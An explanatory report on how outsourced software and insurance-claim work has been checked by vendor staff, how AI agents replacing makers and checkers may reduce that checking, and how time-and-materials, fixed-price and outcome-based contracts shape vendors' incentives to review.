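# Who can check outsourced code and decisions when AI agents do the work

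## How outsourced work was checked before AI agents

Outsourcing means paying an outside firm to do work that an organisation might otherwise do with its own staff. The organisation that pays for and uses the work is the client, and the firm it contracts is the vendor. Offshoring means moving work to another country, usually because labour costs less there. The two often go together, but a company can offshore work to its own subsidiary abroad or outsource it to a firm in the same country. Outsourcing office work, such as claims, invoices, customer service or content moderation, is called business-process outsourcing. The research firm Gartner put that business at $234 billion in 2005, according to *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services* (2009), a field study of offshore office work.

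Much outsourced work went to India and the Philippines, where vendors have begun to give part of it to AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as writing and submitting a code change. Clients cannot watch a vendor's staff from another continent, so they have always relied on checks, nearly all of them done by people. Judging what an agent can replace requires knowing who those people were, what they looked at and how much they caught.

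The vendor's workforce was usually shaped like a pyramid. Indian IT firms hired new graduates in large numbers and kept a lean layer of team leads, managers and client-relations executives above them, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs Signal Collapse of IT Sector’s Traditional Talent Pyramid*. An older DNA article, *IT firms raise ratio of juniors in staff*, cites a brokerage analyst who put the ratio of new to experienced staff at about 70:30 at Infosys, one of the largest Indian vendors, and at 55:45 at the other top firms. Another brokerage quoted in the article said many clients had resisted so junior a mix. Presumably they accepted it in part because someone more experienced reviewed the juniors' work.

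Project teams were small. *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance* (Ramasubbu and Balan, 2007) covers 42 projects at one large vendor, with teams that averaged 11 people and ranged from 2 to 30. When the vendor won a contract, part of the team flew from India to the United States and typically stayed until the client signed off. The rest worked from India.

### One code change

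An American bank, for example, might want its website to warn customers when a card is about to expire. A junior developer at its vendor's office in India would write the change.

The developer is the first to check outsourced code, by rereading it and running it a few times. In the classroom data behind *Quality Is Free*, a study of programmers learning a structured way of working, personal reviews could remove 60% or more of defects before testing began. A junior developer with a deadline probably catches fewer than a student whose exercise is to review carefully. The client doesn't see this review, except perhaps as hours on a timesheet.

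The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author examines a proposed code change. On many projects today, the developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the product. Older offshore projects often used forms. *Development and Application of New Quality Model for Software Projects* (Karnavel and Dillibabu, 2014) reproduces one from a credit-card project at a highly rated Indian vendor. The reviewer recorded each issue's severity, the part of the program it affected, whether anyone had tested that part, and how the author resolved it. The form lists three low-severity issues, two about the way the author wrote a condition and one about confusing labels. A client that shares the vendor's code repository can read each comment on a pull request, but it has to ask for a form, which otherwise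 stays in the vendor's files.

Even the vendor could not easily tell whether a review had been a good one. Infosys recorded how many defects its reviews normally found and how fast its reviewers normally read, and managers looked into any review outside the usual range. Jalote, Dinesh and colleagues describe this system in *Quantitative Quality Management through Defect Prediction and Statistical Process Control* and point out that a low defect count could mean either that the author made few mistakes or that the reviewer did not look properly. Managers had to use other signs, such as the effort spent, to decide which it was.

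The team lead then checks whether the change fits the design and does what the bank asked for, though on a busy project the lead checks only some of the changes. It is hard to judge from India whether a change meets the bank's request. In Ramasubbu's slides *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance* (2008), which accompany the 2007 paper, a developer recalls working on a customer's system from offshore for more than a year without understanding why the on-site coordinator kept asking for changes. The developer learned what the users expected only after visiting the client, and found it hard to pass that knowledge on to colleagues back home. The coordinator, who works at or near the client's premises, is often the only reviewer the client meets in person.

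After the reviews, the vendor tests the software. Unit tests check one piece of code alone, integration tests check several pieces together, and system tests check the whole product. The client may receive a report of the results but rarely watches the tests or knows which cases the testers left out.

The last check is the acceptance test, in which the client tests the delivered work before accepting and paying for it. The bank's staff try the new warning on realistic accounts and report any problems. If they are satisfied, the change goes live. A mistake that passes every check and reaches live use is called an escaped error.

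Vendors spent many hours on these checks. *Work Dispersion, Process-Based Learning and Offshore Software Development Performance* (Ramasubbu, Mithas and colleagues, 2008) gives the full time record of one project that took 13,628 person-hours. Staff spent 2,162 hours writing new modules and joining them to existing applications, and 626 hours inspecting the code, or roughly one hour of inspection for every three and a half of coding. Unit testing took another 921 hours and integration testing 708, including preparing test cases and making repairs. Acceptance testing was nominally the client's check, but it relied heavily on the vendor's staff, who logged 801 hours under it, including 250 preparing test cases and 150 running the tests.

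Auditors also checked whether a project followed its procedures, but they did not read each change. According to Kumar and Ramakrishnan (2011), in *IEEE Computer Society/Software Engineering Institute Software Process Achievement (SPA) Award 2009*, Infosys had a quality department that reported to its board and a pool of more than 2,000 certified auditors. The company used software to pick projects for audit based on risk, and logged the findings of clients' own audits in the same system. This is the company's own account, in a report on an award it had won, but it indicates that clients could look beyond the finished product by sending auditors.

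### One insurance claim

Office work went through fewer stages. Suppose a homeowner claims for storm damage to a roof, and the insurer has outsourced its claims handling.

A processor at the vendor, called the maker, opens the file, enters the details, confirms that the policy covers the damage and works out the payment. The maker cannot release the money. A second person, the checker, who is usually more senior, compares the entries with the documents in the same file and approves the payment or sends it back. The rule that one person prepares a transaction or decision and another approves it is called maker-checker. It guards against fraud as well as error, since nobody can pay a claim alone. If the vendor works inside the insurer's own claims system, the insurer can see both names and the time of each action, but not whether the checker read the documents.

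Some days later, a quality team at the vendor reworks a sample of finished claims. The vendor reports the share with errors, and the insurer compares it with the service level, a measured standard the vendor must meet, such as 99% of claims processed correctly. The insurer may also draw its own sample, which is the part of the process it sees best.

Unlike maker-checker, sampling is useful mainly for measuring errors, because most claims never enter the sample. If the quality team re-examines 5% of claims and finds nine in ten of the errors in them, it catches only 4.5% of all errors. When the error rate rises, managers can see which processor needs training or which instruction is unclear, and the client has grounds to demand a penalty.

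How well a client can check outsourced work depends on the kind of work. *Determinants Of Output Quality* followed 196 outsourced processes at 13 firms for 18 months, measuring them every quarter. Managers said that they could inspect quantitative work easily and accurately, but that work involving interpretation, persuasion or subjective judgment was costly to inspect. The most extreme example was a financial report on a company for a merger or acquisition. Checking whether it met the client's standards took almost as much work as writing it. Contractual penalties for poor quality were also much less effective where inspection was hard, because the client could not reliably tell when to impose them. An insurance claim involves both kinds of work. Anyone can recompute the payment, but deciding whether a storm or years of neglect damaged the roof takes judgment.

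Clients could check work before it was finished by posting one of their own managers at the vendor's site or by following the work through a shared information system. *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services* reports preliminary results in which both methods were associated with higher quality, but it gives no effect sizes. Jayanty (2006), in *Studies in process quality, risk and governance in offshore outsourcing of services*, describes an offshore vendor that used such monitoring to take on highly complex processes with little disruption.

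### How many errors escape

A simple formula connects the checks. Suppose the work contains N errors and passes through several checks, and let d be the share of the errors reaching a check that the check catches. Each check then lets through a share of 1 − d, and the number of escaped errors is

escaped errors = N × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ)

for k checks. With 100 errors and three checks that catch 50%, 40% and 30%, the result is 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21. If the vendor drops the first check and changes nothing else, 42 errors escape, twice as many. If it puts in its place a check that catches 70%, only 12.6 escape, fewer than at the start. A vendor that removes human reviewers may therefore make its product worse or better. What each check catches matters as well as how many checks there are.

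*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives the following rough averages and ranges of d for software. It is a consultant's summary that draws on more than 13,000 projects. The figures describe software projects in general, mostly American ones, and offshore projects may have differed.

| Check | Average share of defects caught | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Author rereads own code | 45% | 25–55% |
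| Informal peer review | 50% | 35–60% |
| Formal code inspection | 85% | 60–96% |
| Unit testing (manual) | 38% | 15–50% |
| System testing | 42% | 27–55% |
| Acceptance testing | 35% | 15–40% |

Apart from formal inspection, no single check in ordinary use catches much more than half of the errors. In a formal inspection, several people prepare separately and then go through the code together with a checklist, which makes it expensive. Several ordinary checks in sequence catch many more errors than any one of them. If a change passes through the author's rereading, an informal peer review, unit testing, system testing and acceptance testing at these average rates, about 6 errors in 100 escape. Without the peer review, about 13 escape.

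Repairs also introduce some defects. Jones gives the example of a program with 5,000 defects and four rounds of testing, which catch 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects present, and assumes that 7% of repairs create a new defect. If repairs created none, about 700 defects would remain. Jones arrives at 613 because the worksheet mostly subtracts the faulty repairs from the remaining defects instead of adding them. With that error corrected, about 835 defects reach the customer.

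Some errors are harder to catch than others, which the formula also leaves out. In Jones's averages, projects removed 95% of coding errors before delivery but only 77% of errors in the requirements, the statement of what the software should do. As a result, requirements errors accounted for about 31% of the defects customers received, and coding errors for 12%. That fits the experience of the developer who could not make sense of the coordinator's requests. A colleague in the same office can spot a badly written condition, but may share the author's misunderstanding of what the bank wants.

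The formula's most important assumption is that the checks miss errors independently. Multiplying the shares is correct only if an error that slipped past one check is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. Suppose instead that the three checks in the first example all catch the same easy errors. The check with the 50% rate then catches everything the other two could have caught, and 50 errors escape instead of 21. Real checks probably fall between these two cases, and the overlap may be greater when AI agents review other agents' work.

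### Results at highly rated offshore vendors

Offshore vendors kept unusually good records, partly because clients chose vendors by their ratings. The most important rating was the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale from Carnegie Mellon University for how disciplined a firm's software processes are. The best data come from vendors at level 5, the top level.

Infosys was one of them. Jalote and colleagues reported that, in about 2000, reviews of requirements and designs found 15–20% of the known defects in its projects, code reviews and unit tests 50–70%, integration and system tests 20–28%, and the client's acceptance test 5–10%. These percentages should not be used as values of d in the formula, because they leave out defects that nobody found. An acceptance test that found 8 of 100 known defects may have caught most of the defects left by then, or very few of them. By these figures,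 Infosys's own staff found at least nine in ten of the known defects before the client began testing, so a client that judged the vendor's checks by its own acceptance test saw only the last 5–10% of those defects.

The most detailed evidence on what the checks achieved comes from Narayan Ramasubbu and co-authors, who studied an unnamed level-5 vendor with more than 19,000 employees. Their 2004 paper covered more than forty projects, and their 2007 and 2008 papers covered 42 each. The two later papers give matching descriptions of the vendor, so they are best treated as one body of evidence analysed in different ways, not as independent confirmations.

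Ramasubbu and Balan compared the effort each project put into its checks with the number of distinct problems the client reported in acceptance tests and trials. Reviews, which included code inspection and status meetings, took an average of 22% of project hours (ranging from 9% to 43%), while testing and the resulting repairs took 20% (4% to 45%). Projects that tested more had fewer client-reported problems. A 1% increase in the share of effort devoted to testing was associated with a 0.66% rise in the quality score, which goes up as reported problems go down. Training, planning and the management of software versions were also associated with higher quality. Reviews had no statistically significant effect on quality, but they had the largest effect on productivity of the three groups of activities. *Effect of Quality Management Practices in Distributed Offshore Software Development* (Ramasubbu,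 Mithas and colleagues, 2004) had reported a similar pattern, linking reviews to productivity and testing to quality.

The reviews may still have caught defects. With only 42 projects, the estimate for reviews is so imprecise that their true effect on quality could be as large as that of testing. The testing result is also somewhat fragile, since it is significant only at the 10% level in another version of the model, in Ramasubbu's slides. The studies also measured hours, and an hour in a status meeting catches no defects. Managers may have ordered more reviews on projects that were already in trouble, which would make reviews look less useful than they were. Finally, a review that finds an error early saves the work of finding and repairing it later. If testing would have caught that error anyway, the review improves productivity but not the quality the client sees. This last explanation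 seems the most natural one for the productivity result, though the data cannot confirm it.

In their 2008 paper, Ramasubbu and colleagues measured dispersion, or how evenly each project divided its work between the American and Indian sites. They defined quality as the amount of code per problem the client reported before the warranty ended. A 1% increase in dispersion was associated with a fall of about 1.5% in quality and 0.7% in productivity. Ramasubbu and Balan had found no significant direct effect of dispersion on quality, using a different model and a different measure of quality, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. In the 2008 study, more effort on structured processes and on learning from the work offset part of the penalty. Quality rose with time spent learning why errors occurred and what made inspections effective. Time spent learning through practical routines, such as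 correcting defects found in reviews, was associated with higher productivity but had no significant effect on quality.

These results are the historical baseline for human checking of offshore software, but they probably make that checking look better than it usually was. All 42 projects in the 2008 paper were custom business applications built by a vendor with the highest available rating under fixed-price contracts, which pay a set sum for a specified deliverable. Less disciplined vendors may have reviewed and tested much less. The quality measure also counted only problems that clients reported, so it left out errors that the client's testers overlooked and that caused no visible trouble before the warranty ran out.

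## Which people leave when a vendor turns to AI agents

The checks behind those results depended on the vendor's own staff, such as the colleague who reviewed the code, the tester, or the senior processor who approved the claim. When a vendor gives work to agents, the checks that remain depend partly on which of these people it keeps. By late 2026 the large vendors had cut some experienced staff and faced heavy price pressure, but most were still adding employees overall.

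### Jobs, hiring and headcount

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT vendor, cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Reuters report *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026). Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) puts the layoffs at nearly 20,000, perhaps because it also counts people who left in other ways. Cognizant, an American vendor with many staff in India, set aside $200–270 million for severance between April and December 2026, according to *Cognizant to spend up to $320 million on AI-led restructuring, workforce impacted* (Das, 2026). The headline of *IT layoffs* (Gupta, 2026) suggests that Cognizant may cut up to 15,000 jobs, mostly in India, but that number is unconfirmed.

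Even so, the five largest Indian vendors added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, when the TCS layoffs held the total down. The latest headcounts come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), and Cognizant's second-quarter results (2026).

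| Vendor | Employees | Date | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | September 2026 | +4,258 |
| Cognizant | 356,700 | June 2026 | −900 |
| Infosys | 332,542 | September 2026 | +4,480 |

Cognizant had 12,900 more employees than a year earlier, though some may have come from a company it finished buying eight days before the count. Infosys had 551 more.

V. Balakrishnan, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone" because coding agents can do basic coding. Vendors have also warned that they may hire fewer new graduates than before. So far the decline is uneven. TCS took on 10,000 graduates in the September quarter and expects 25,000 over the financial year. Infosys hired 8,000 in six months and is aiming for 20,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October, though it still planned to match the previous year's 7,500.

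Losing experienced staff may matter more for checking. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that vendors were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly those with five to twelve years of experience in application maintenance, manual testing and support. Sharma gave no numbers, but the headcounts are consistent with this. If TCS hired 10,000 graduates in a quarter and grew by only 4,258 people, the rest of its workforce shrank by about 5,700. Some of that decline would have happened without AI, since vendors have long hired graduates to replace experienced people who resign.

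Sharma's account suggests that vendors are losing some of the people who check code as well as juniors who write it. People with five to twelve years' experience are the most likely to review juniors' code or lead a team. Manual testing is also a check, and Ramasubbu and Balan linked it to higher quality.

Vendors' own figures on AI-written code are hard to interpret. Cognizant (2026) said on its June-quarter earnings call that over 40% of its software development was "AI-assisted". *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that the share was over 50% by the end of September. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a suggested line to a complete change written by an agent, so these figures don't measure how much of the code AI wrote. They also don't show how much of the code a person reviewed.

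### Three kinds of replacement

"AI is replacing outsourced workers" can mean that an agent replaces the maker while a person still checks the work, that agents replace both the maker and the checker, or that the client takes the work back and runs agents itself. The table shows how each change would affect the older sequence of checks. These effects are deduced from that sequence rather than observed at any vendor.

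| Check | Agent replaces the maker | Agents replace maker and checker | Client runs the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's rereading | The agent, or the person directing it | The agent | The agent, or the client's developer |
| Code review or claim approval | Vendor's reviewer or checker | Another agent, with people handling exceptions | Client's staff |
| Team lead's check | Vendor's lead | Vendor's lead, if anyone | Client's lead |
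| Tests before delivery | Vendor's testers and automated tests | Mostly automated tests | Client's testers and automated tests |
| Sample of finished office work | Vendor's quality team; client may draw its own | Vendor's quality team; client may draw its own | Client only |
| Acceptance test | Client, with the vendor's help | Client, with the vendor's help | Client alone, before release |

**An agent replaces the maker.** For Odyssey Logistics, a seven-person Cognizant team used Devin, an AI software engineer from Cognition, to convert old code. Cognizant reported that the team delivered about a third more and saved the client 37% compared with the conventional approach. The account in Gandharv does not cover who reviewed the converted code.

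This arrangement nominally keeps nearly every check, but two of them can merge. A developer who tells an agent what to write and then reads the result is partly an author rereading the work and partly a reviewer. If the vendor counts that one reading as both checks, the work loses one. At Jones's average rates, replacing the author's rereading and the peer review with a single reading as good as a peer review would let about 12 in 100 errors escape, up from about 6. This assumes the agent makes as many errors as the junior did, though it may make fewer.

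The reviewers' workload also matters. If a vendor's reviewers must handle a third more code in the same hours, they have a quarter less time for each change.

**Agents replace the maker and the checker.** Cognizant sells such a system to health insurers through its TriZetto software. Agents process eligible routine pending claims and send exceptions and complex cases to human reviewers. The description implies that no person approves routine claims, and doesn't specify whether the reviewers work for the insurer or the vendor.

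Much then depends on how the system picks out exceptions, because reviewers see only those claims. If the system wrongly treats a claim as routine, the mistake will be found only through a complaint or a later sample, which most claims never enter. With code, about 23 errors in 100 would escape at Jones's rates if nothing replaced the author's rereading and the peer review. The real number should be lower, since agents catch some errors, but how much lower depends on how well they review one another's work.

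Cognizant is at least starting with work that is relatively easy to check. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar, described the first targets as bounded tasks with structured inputs, measurable outcomes, high volumes and short feedback loops. But the targets also include drug safety and insurance operations, where some cases require judgment.

**The client takes the work back.** Industry executives told Reuters that vendors were losing some work entirely because clients could use AI to do it themselves. When the contract ends, the client loses the vendor's reviewers, testers, quality team and auditors. Their duties fall to the client's staff, including the retained team that used to specify, supervise and accept the outsourced work.

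The client may underestimate how much work that is. At Infosys, staff found nearly all the known defects before the client began testing, and elsewhere even the acceptance test relied heavily on the vendor's staff. But a client that runs its own agents can see every change and every test, and its developers can ask a colleague what a requirement means.

The client also needs enough people to review the work. Webindia123's *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure* (2026) summarises a report by the brokerage Kotak, in which some financial firms claimed productivity gains of 20–40% in software development. Their technology departments were mostly limiting hiring and using the spare capacity to develop products faster. Kotak also expected AI to reduce the need for more staff in customer service and identity checks. The summary does not link these gains to work taken back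 from vendors, but a bank that takes work back while limiting hiring will have to find reviewers among its existing staff.

Some arrangements fall between these cases. TCS is placing more engineers inside clients' organisations to speed up their use of AI, and Cognizant plans similar roles. A vendor's employee may therefore end up checking an agent that the client runs.

### Why a price cut can fall on checking

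Clients want a share of the savings from AI. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized vendor Persistent Systems, told Reuters that its clients were asking to pay 25% to 30% less for the same work, delivered faster. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing their prices. Joshi was criticising competitors' bids, so these figures are weaker evidence than a signed contract. Infosys told analysts that it had walked away from contracts that were no longer economically viable.

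Faster coding alone probably can't pay for discounts this large. In the project whose time record Ramasubbu and colleagues published, coding took only 16% of the hours. Even if an agent had written all the code instantly, the vendor would still have needed to save another 9% of the total hours to reach a 25% cut. Inspection and testing together took 22%, and would have been an obvious place to look for those savings.

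The rivals' promises are harder still to meet. If a 70% productivity gain means 70% more output per hour, the same work takes 41% fewer hours, but coding and checking together made up only 38% of this project. One project from the 2000s is only a rough guide, though, and agents can also speed up design, documentation and test writing. A vendor can also accept a lower profit or use cheaper staff.

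Vendors may be tempted to save money on review because clients don't notice at delivery that it is missing. Reviewers' hours cost money now, while the errors they would have caught may surface months later, perhaps after the warranty has expired. A client sees late delivery or a failed acceptance test immediately, but rarely sees how long someone spent reading the code. Even Infosys's own managers could not judge a review by its defect count alone. The strength of the temptation depends partly on whether the client pays for hours, for a finished product or for results.

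Vendors do have some reason to resist cutting reviews. They may have to repair defects under warranty at their own expense, and Ramasubbu and Balan linked reviews to higher productivity, so a vendor that cuts them may lose some of the savings to rework. None of the reports on lower prices identifies a vendor that cut reviews to meet a lower price. The arithmetic makes the worry reasonable, but clients would need project records to know whether vendors have done this.

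### Whether freed staff become supervisors

Vendors describe the change more favourably, saying that agents take over routine work and the people who used to do it supervise the agents, so checking could even improve. An internal Cognizant memo from October 2026 is consistent with this view. *Cognizant Plans to Align Job Titles With AI-Related Work* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a report by the newspaper Mint, says the memo divides jobs into current, evolving and future states. In the future state, employees coordinate and oversee work supported by AI. The first group consists of delivery staff at associate director level and below, in countries that include India and the Philippines.

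The memo is evidence of what Cognizant intends, but the company expects pay, grades, reporting lines and performance procedures to stay the same, so an employee could get a supervisor's title without more time to review. The coverage does not include the number of people who will check agents' work or a limit on how much each person must check.

Cognizant also plans to train 5,000 "Frontier Certified Engineers" and 10,000 "Frontier Business Operators", together equal to about 4% of its June headcount. The company says their purpose is to turn AI capability into measurable business results, which may include checking but is much broader. Thiru Arohi, Cognizant's chief learning officer, said of the programme, "What we are scaling is not headcount". Sharma, at TeamLease Digital, doubted that people losing traditional jobs would have the skills for the new ones. If Sharma is right, many of the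 testers and support staff who leave will not return as supervisors of agents.

Vendors also sell products for governing agents. *Indian IT firms develop AI agent controls as security concerns rise* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS won a contract to build a global insurer a "control tower" for its own and third parties' agents. TCS says clients will need access controls, security, cost controls and policy enforcement, among other things. Cognizant has launched a platform for monitoring agents' behaviour and performance in real time. Such tools can stop an agent from opening a file it isn't allowed to see, and their logs may help a client work out afterwards what went wrong. They are less likely to catch an agent that follows every rule and still misjudges whether a storm damaged a roof, because a person or another system has to examine the claim itself to find that error.

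Cognizant's survey suggests that many organisations have not reached even this level of control. Only 38% of respondents said they had complete visibility into the AI in their environments, and 83% had experienced an AI-related security incident in the previous two years. Among those that rated themselves best in class at a particular kind of protection, between 67% and 78% had still experienced an incident. Cognizant sells remedies for these problems. The survey is also only indirect evidence about checking, because it concerns security rather than mistakes in code or claims.

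The figures vendors publish don't show whether supervision has grown. Cognizant's results give total headcount and the rate at which technical staff resign, but not how many employees are developers, reviewers or testers. Its revenue per employee rose by more than 3% in the third quarter. That is small compared with the savings clients are demanding, though falling prices could hide a larger rise in output per employee. The measure also excludes trainees, so it is a poor guide to how many people are working on each project.

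The most important missing figure is the number of reviewers on each outsourced project before and after the vendor starts using agents, which no public dataset appears to contain. The vendors' results and earnings reports cited here also omit the hours spent reviewing each change, the share of agents' work that a person examines in full, and how experienced that person is. Ramasubbu and colleagues could study human checking at an offshore vendor because the vendor gave them project-level records of who spent time on what. Without similar records from vendors that use agents, researchers can't tell whether a rise in total headcount puts more reviewers on a client's project or none.

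## What the contract pays for and what it lets the client see

A client can usually find out who reviewed its work only if its contract gives it the right to ask. The contract also affects how much the vendor gains by checking and who pays when a mistake gets through. The client pays for the vendor's hours and costs under a time-and-materials contract, a set sum under a fixed-price contract, and a fee tied to measured results under an outcome-based contract. As vendors adopt agents, some of their work is moving to outcome-based contracts, where the client usually learns the least about who did the checking.

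### Who pays for an error

The table shows the usual position under each type of contract. Individual contracts vary, and many combine two types.

| | Time-and-materials | Fixed-price | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of an error | The client, which pays for the repair hours | The vendor until the warranty ends, then the client | The vendor, up to the fee at stake, if the measure registers the error; otherwise the client |
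| What the vendor gains by checking | Hours it can bill | Less unpaid rework | A better chance of earning the full fee |
| What the client can usually observe | Named staff and their hours | The deliverable and its test results | The measured results |

A client that pays by the hour pays for the time spent making a mistake and the time spent fixing it, unless the contract requires free repairs. *The Power of Renegotiation and Monitoring in Software Outsourcing* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of British Columbia's Ministry of Health, which expected to pay IBM $16.2 million to implement a system under a time-and-materials contract. After renegotiation, the payment rose to $73.5 million. The larger sum covered much more work, but fixing bugs during testing also contributed to the overrun.

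In return, the client can see who worked on the project and for how long. But vendors tend to put their best people on fixed-price projects, where overruns come out of the vendor's own profit, as Gopal and Koka note in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*. Clients that pay by the hour can specify the skills they want but find it hard to verify that they got them. The vendor also earns more when a project runs longer, even if the cause is rework. The client therefore has to monitor the work. In Huang and colleagues' model, a time-and-materials contract with no monitoring is equivalent to a fixed-price one.

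Agents could make timesheets more useful. If an agent writes the code, people spend their remaining hours mostly on specifying the work and checking it, so a timesheet that separated the two would show the client how much time people spent on review.

A fixed price gives the vendor a reason to catch errors it would otherwise have to repair for nothing. Suppose a review costs the vendor $2,000 and catches four errors, each of which would cost $1,500 to repair if the client found it under warranty. If the client would find half of them, the review saves the vendor 4 × 0.5 × $1,500 = $3,000, so it is worth doing. If the client would find only one in five, the review saves $1,200, and the vendor makes more money by skipping it, even if each error would cost the client $10,000, because the vendor doesn't bear the client's losses.

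An outcome-based contract can make the vendor bear some of those losses. If the contract also deducts $3,000 from the fee for every error the client finds, the review saves the vendor 4 × 0.2 × $4,500 = $3,600, which makes it worthwhile again. But a deduction of any size has no effect on errors that nobody finds.

### How far vendors have moved to outcome-based contracts

AI puts the most pressure on contracts that charge for people's time. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives the example of three engineers delivering work that used to need five. At the same hourly rates, the vendor would lose 40% of its revenue from that work. A vendor paid by the hour therefore has little reason to use agents, or to tell the client when it does. Some clients are reopening contracts before they expire to get a share of the savings, though a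 Gartner analyst told Dhruvaraj that this was not yet widespread.

K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, told Sai Ishwarbharath B and colleagues at Reuters that about 80% of the company's contracts for finance, human resources and other business services now depend on outcome measures. A person with knowledge of the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) reports that 45% of Cognizant's business-process contracts are outcome-based.

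These percentages cover only office work. Across the Indian vendors' whole business, outcome-based contracts still bring in a small part of revenue, and Infosys has not seen a significant rise in them. Outcome-based payment seems to be spreading first in work where results are easy to count, the same work that managers of offshore processes had found easiest to inspect.

The term "outcome-based pricing" is also loose. Malik defines it as payment for "actual usage or delivered results". A vendor that charges for each invoice it processes would meet that definition, yet it could earn the same fee for an invoice processed wrongly. TCS distinguishes contracts based on output from those based on outcomes, but the public figures don't show how many of its outcome measures concern accuracy.

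It is also unclear how much of the older work vendors billed by the hour. In *AI agents*, a note from the Australian law firm Allens, Mottau and McNamara describe most outsourcing as priced by hours or number of staff. Huang and colleagues cite KPMG figures for 2017 in which fixed-price contracts made up over 49% of deal value and time-and-materials contracts only 2%. The two accounts may differ partly because of how contracts are classified, since a monthly price per employee could fall into either category or neither. Some outcome-based contracts may therefore be replacing fixed-price ones, under which clients already saw little of the vendor's hours.

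Two deals show what the new contracts can look like, although the terms of both come from unnamed people who spoke to Sai Ishwarbharath B and colleagues. Cognizant's February 2026 deal with Daimler Truck splits AI-related cost savings between vendor and client. Under a June 2025 cloud management deal, the German utility E.ON pays HCLTech, another large Indian vendor, nothing for the first year. From the second year, payments depend on efficiency gains and specific business outcomes.

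Both deals reward the vendor for making the work cheaper. Nobody has published the terms that determine whether they also reward it for making the work correct. Suppose a vendor and client split savings equally, and the vendor drops reviews that cost $200,000 a year. Each immediately starts gaining $100,000 a year. The errors those reviews would have caught turn up later in the client's operations, and they reduce the vendor's share only if the contract subtracts their cost from the savings.

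The choice of measure can create the same problem. In an example from *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, each second cut from a process's average completion time is worth $100 a month to the client, and the vendor receives $50 of that as a bonus. If the process includes a human approval, the vendor could earn $2,000 a month by shortening that approval by 40 seconds. Mayer Brown recommends that such contracts define the baseline, the data sources and the client's audit rights. A client could also leave approval time out of the measure, or pay the bonus only if the error rate stays below a limit.

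### Whether paying for results lowers quality

In *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), Gopal and Koka compared 100 offshore software projects at a leading Indian vendor and found higher quality under fixed-price contracts than under time-and-materials ones. A vendor with a fixed fee might be expected to skimp on quality, since it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. They attribute the result to the vendor's exposure to risk under fixed-price contracts, which led it to work more efficiently and assign better-trained people to them. Higher quality also went with higher profit margins for the vendor, but only under fixed-price contracts.

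In the related paper on relational governance, Gopal and Koka found the same pattern in 105 projects at a Bangalore vendor, 61 of them fixed-price and 44 time-and-materials. The samples may overlap, so the two papers may not be independent evidence. They measured quality by averaging five questionnaire items, and fixed-price projects scored about a quarter of a point higher after allowing for size, duration and other differences. Some of that gap may come from the projects rather than the contracts, because simple, well-understood projects are natural candidates for a fixed price. Gopal and Koka corrected for this statistically and got broadly the same results, but no such correction can rule the problem out.

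The measure of quality is a bigger concern, because the scores came from the vendor's own business managers. The researchers considered asking clients but decided that clients would find it hard to judge the quality of software even after delivery. Only 46 of the projects had defect records. Among those, managers gave lower scores to projects with more defects and more requests for changes, which supports the measure. But they also scored fixed-price projects higher than time-and-materials projects with the same numbers of defects and requests. The managers may have seen real differences in quality that these counts don't measure, or they may have thought better of fixed-price projects in general.

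The finding should ease the fear that a fixed price automatically leads to worse work. But it doesn't show that a vendor will prevent errors the client can't detect, because the vendor's risk under a fixed price comes mainly from errors that someone finds.

Theory leads to a similar condition. *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* presents a mathematical model in which fixed-price contracts are often suitable for simple projects with short development times. Time-and-materials contracts work well for more complex projects if the client can audit the vendor efficiently and effectively. In the model, quality-level agreements, a kind of performance-based contract, can reach the first-best outcome, which is the one the two parties would achieve if the client could observe the vendor's effort and write it into the contract. Because the client pays for quality instead of effort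 it can't observe, somebody has to be able to measure quality accurately enough to set the payment.

In *Organizational Control, Incentive Contracts, and Knowledge Transfer in Offshore Business Process Outsourcing*, Liu and Aron (2015) studied 139 offshore processes and a second data set that followed 21 processes over 36 observations each. Output quality was generally higher when contracts tied incentives to quality and when processes were more codifiable, meaning they could be more fully written down as rules.

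Many contracts cover both codifiable work and work that takes judgment, and a strong reward for the measurable part can draw effort away from the rest. *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement* found signs that companies anticipate this. Contracts with hard-to-measure goals were less likely to attach strong incentives to the measurable ones. Companies used more performance metrics where their goals were costly to measure, but contracts with more metrics had fewer satisfactory outcomes, which the study attributes to the way incentives for different tasks interact. This suggests that a client can't solve the problem just by measuring more, but it doesn't prove that adding a metric does harm, because difficult projects may attract more metrics and go badly anyway.

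### What changes when the vendor's effort is computing

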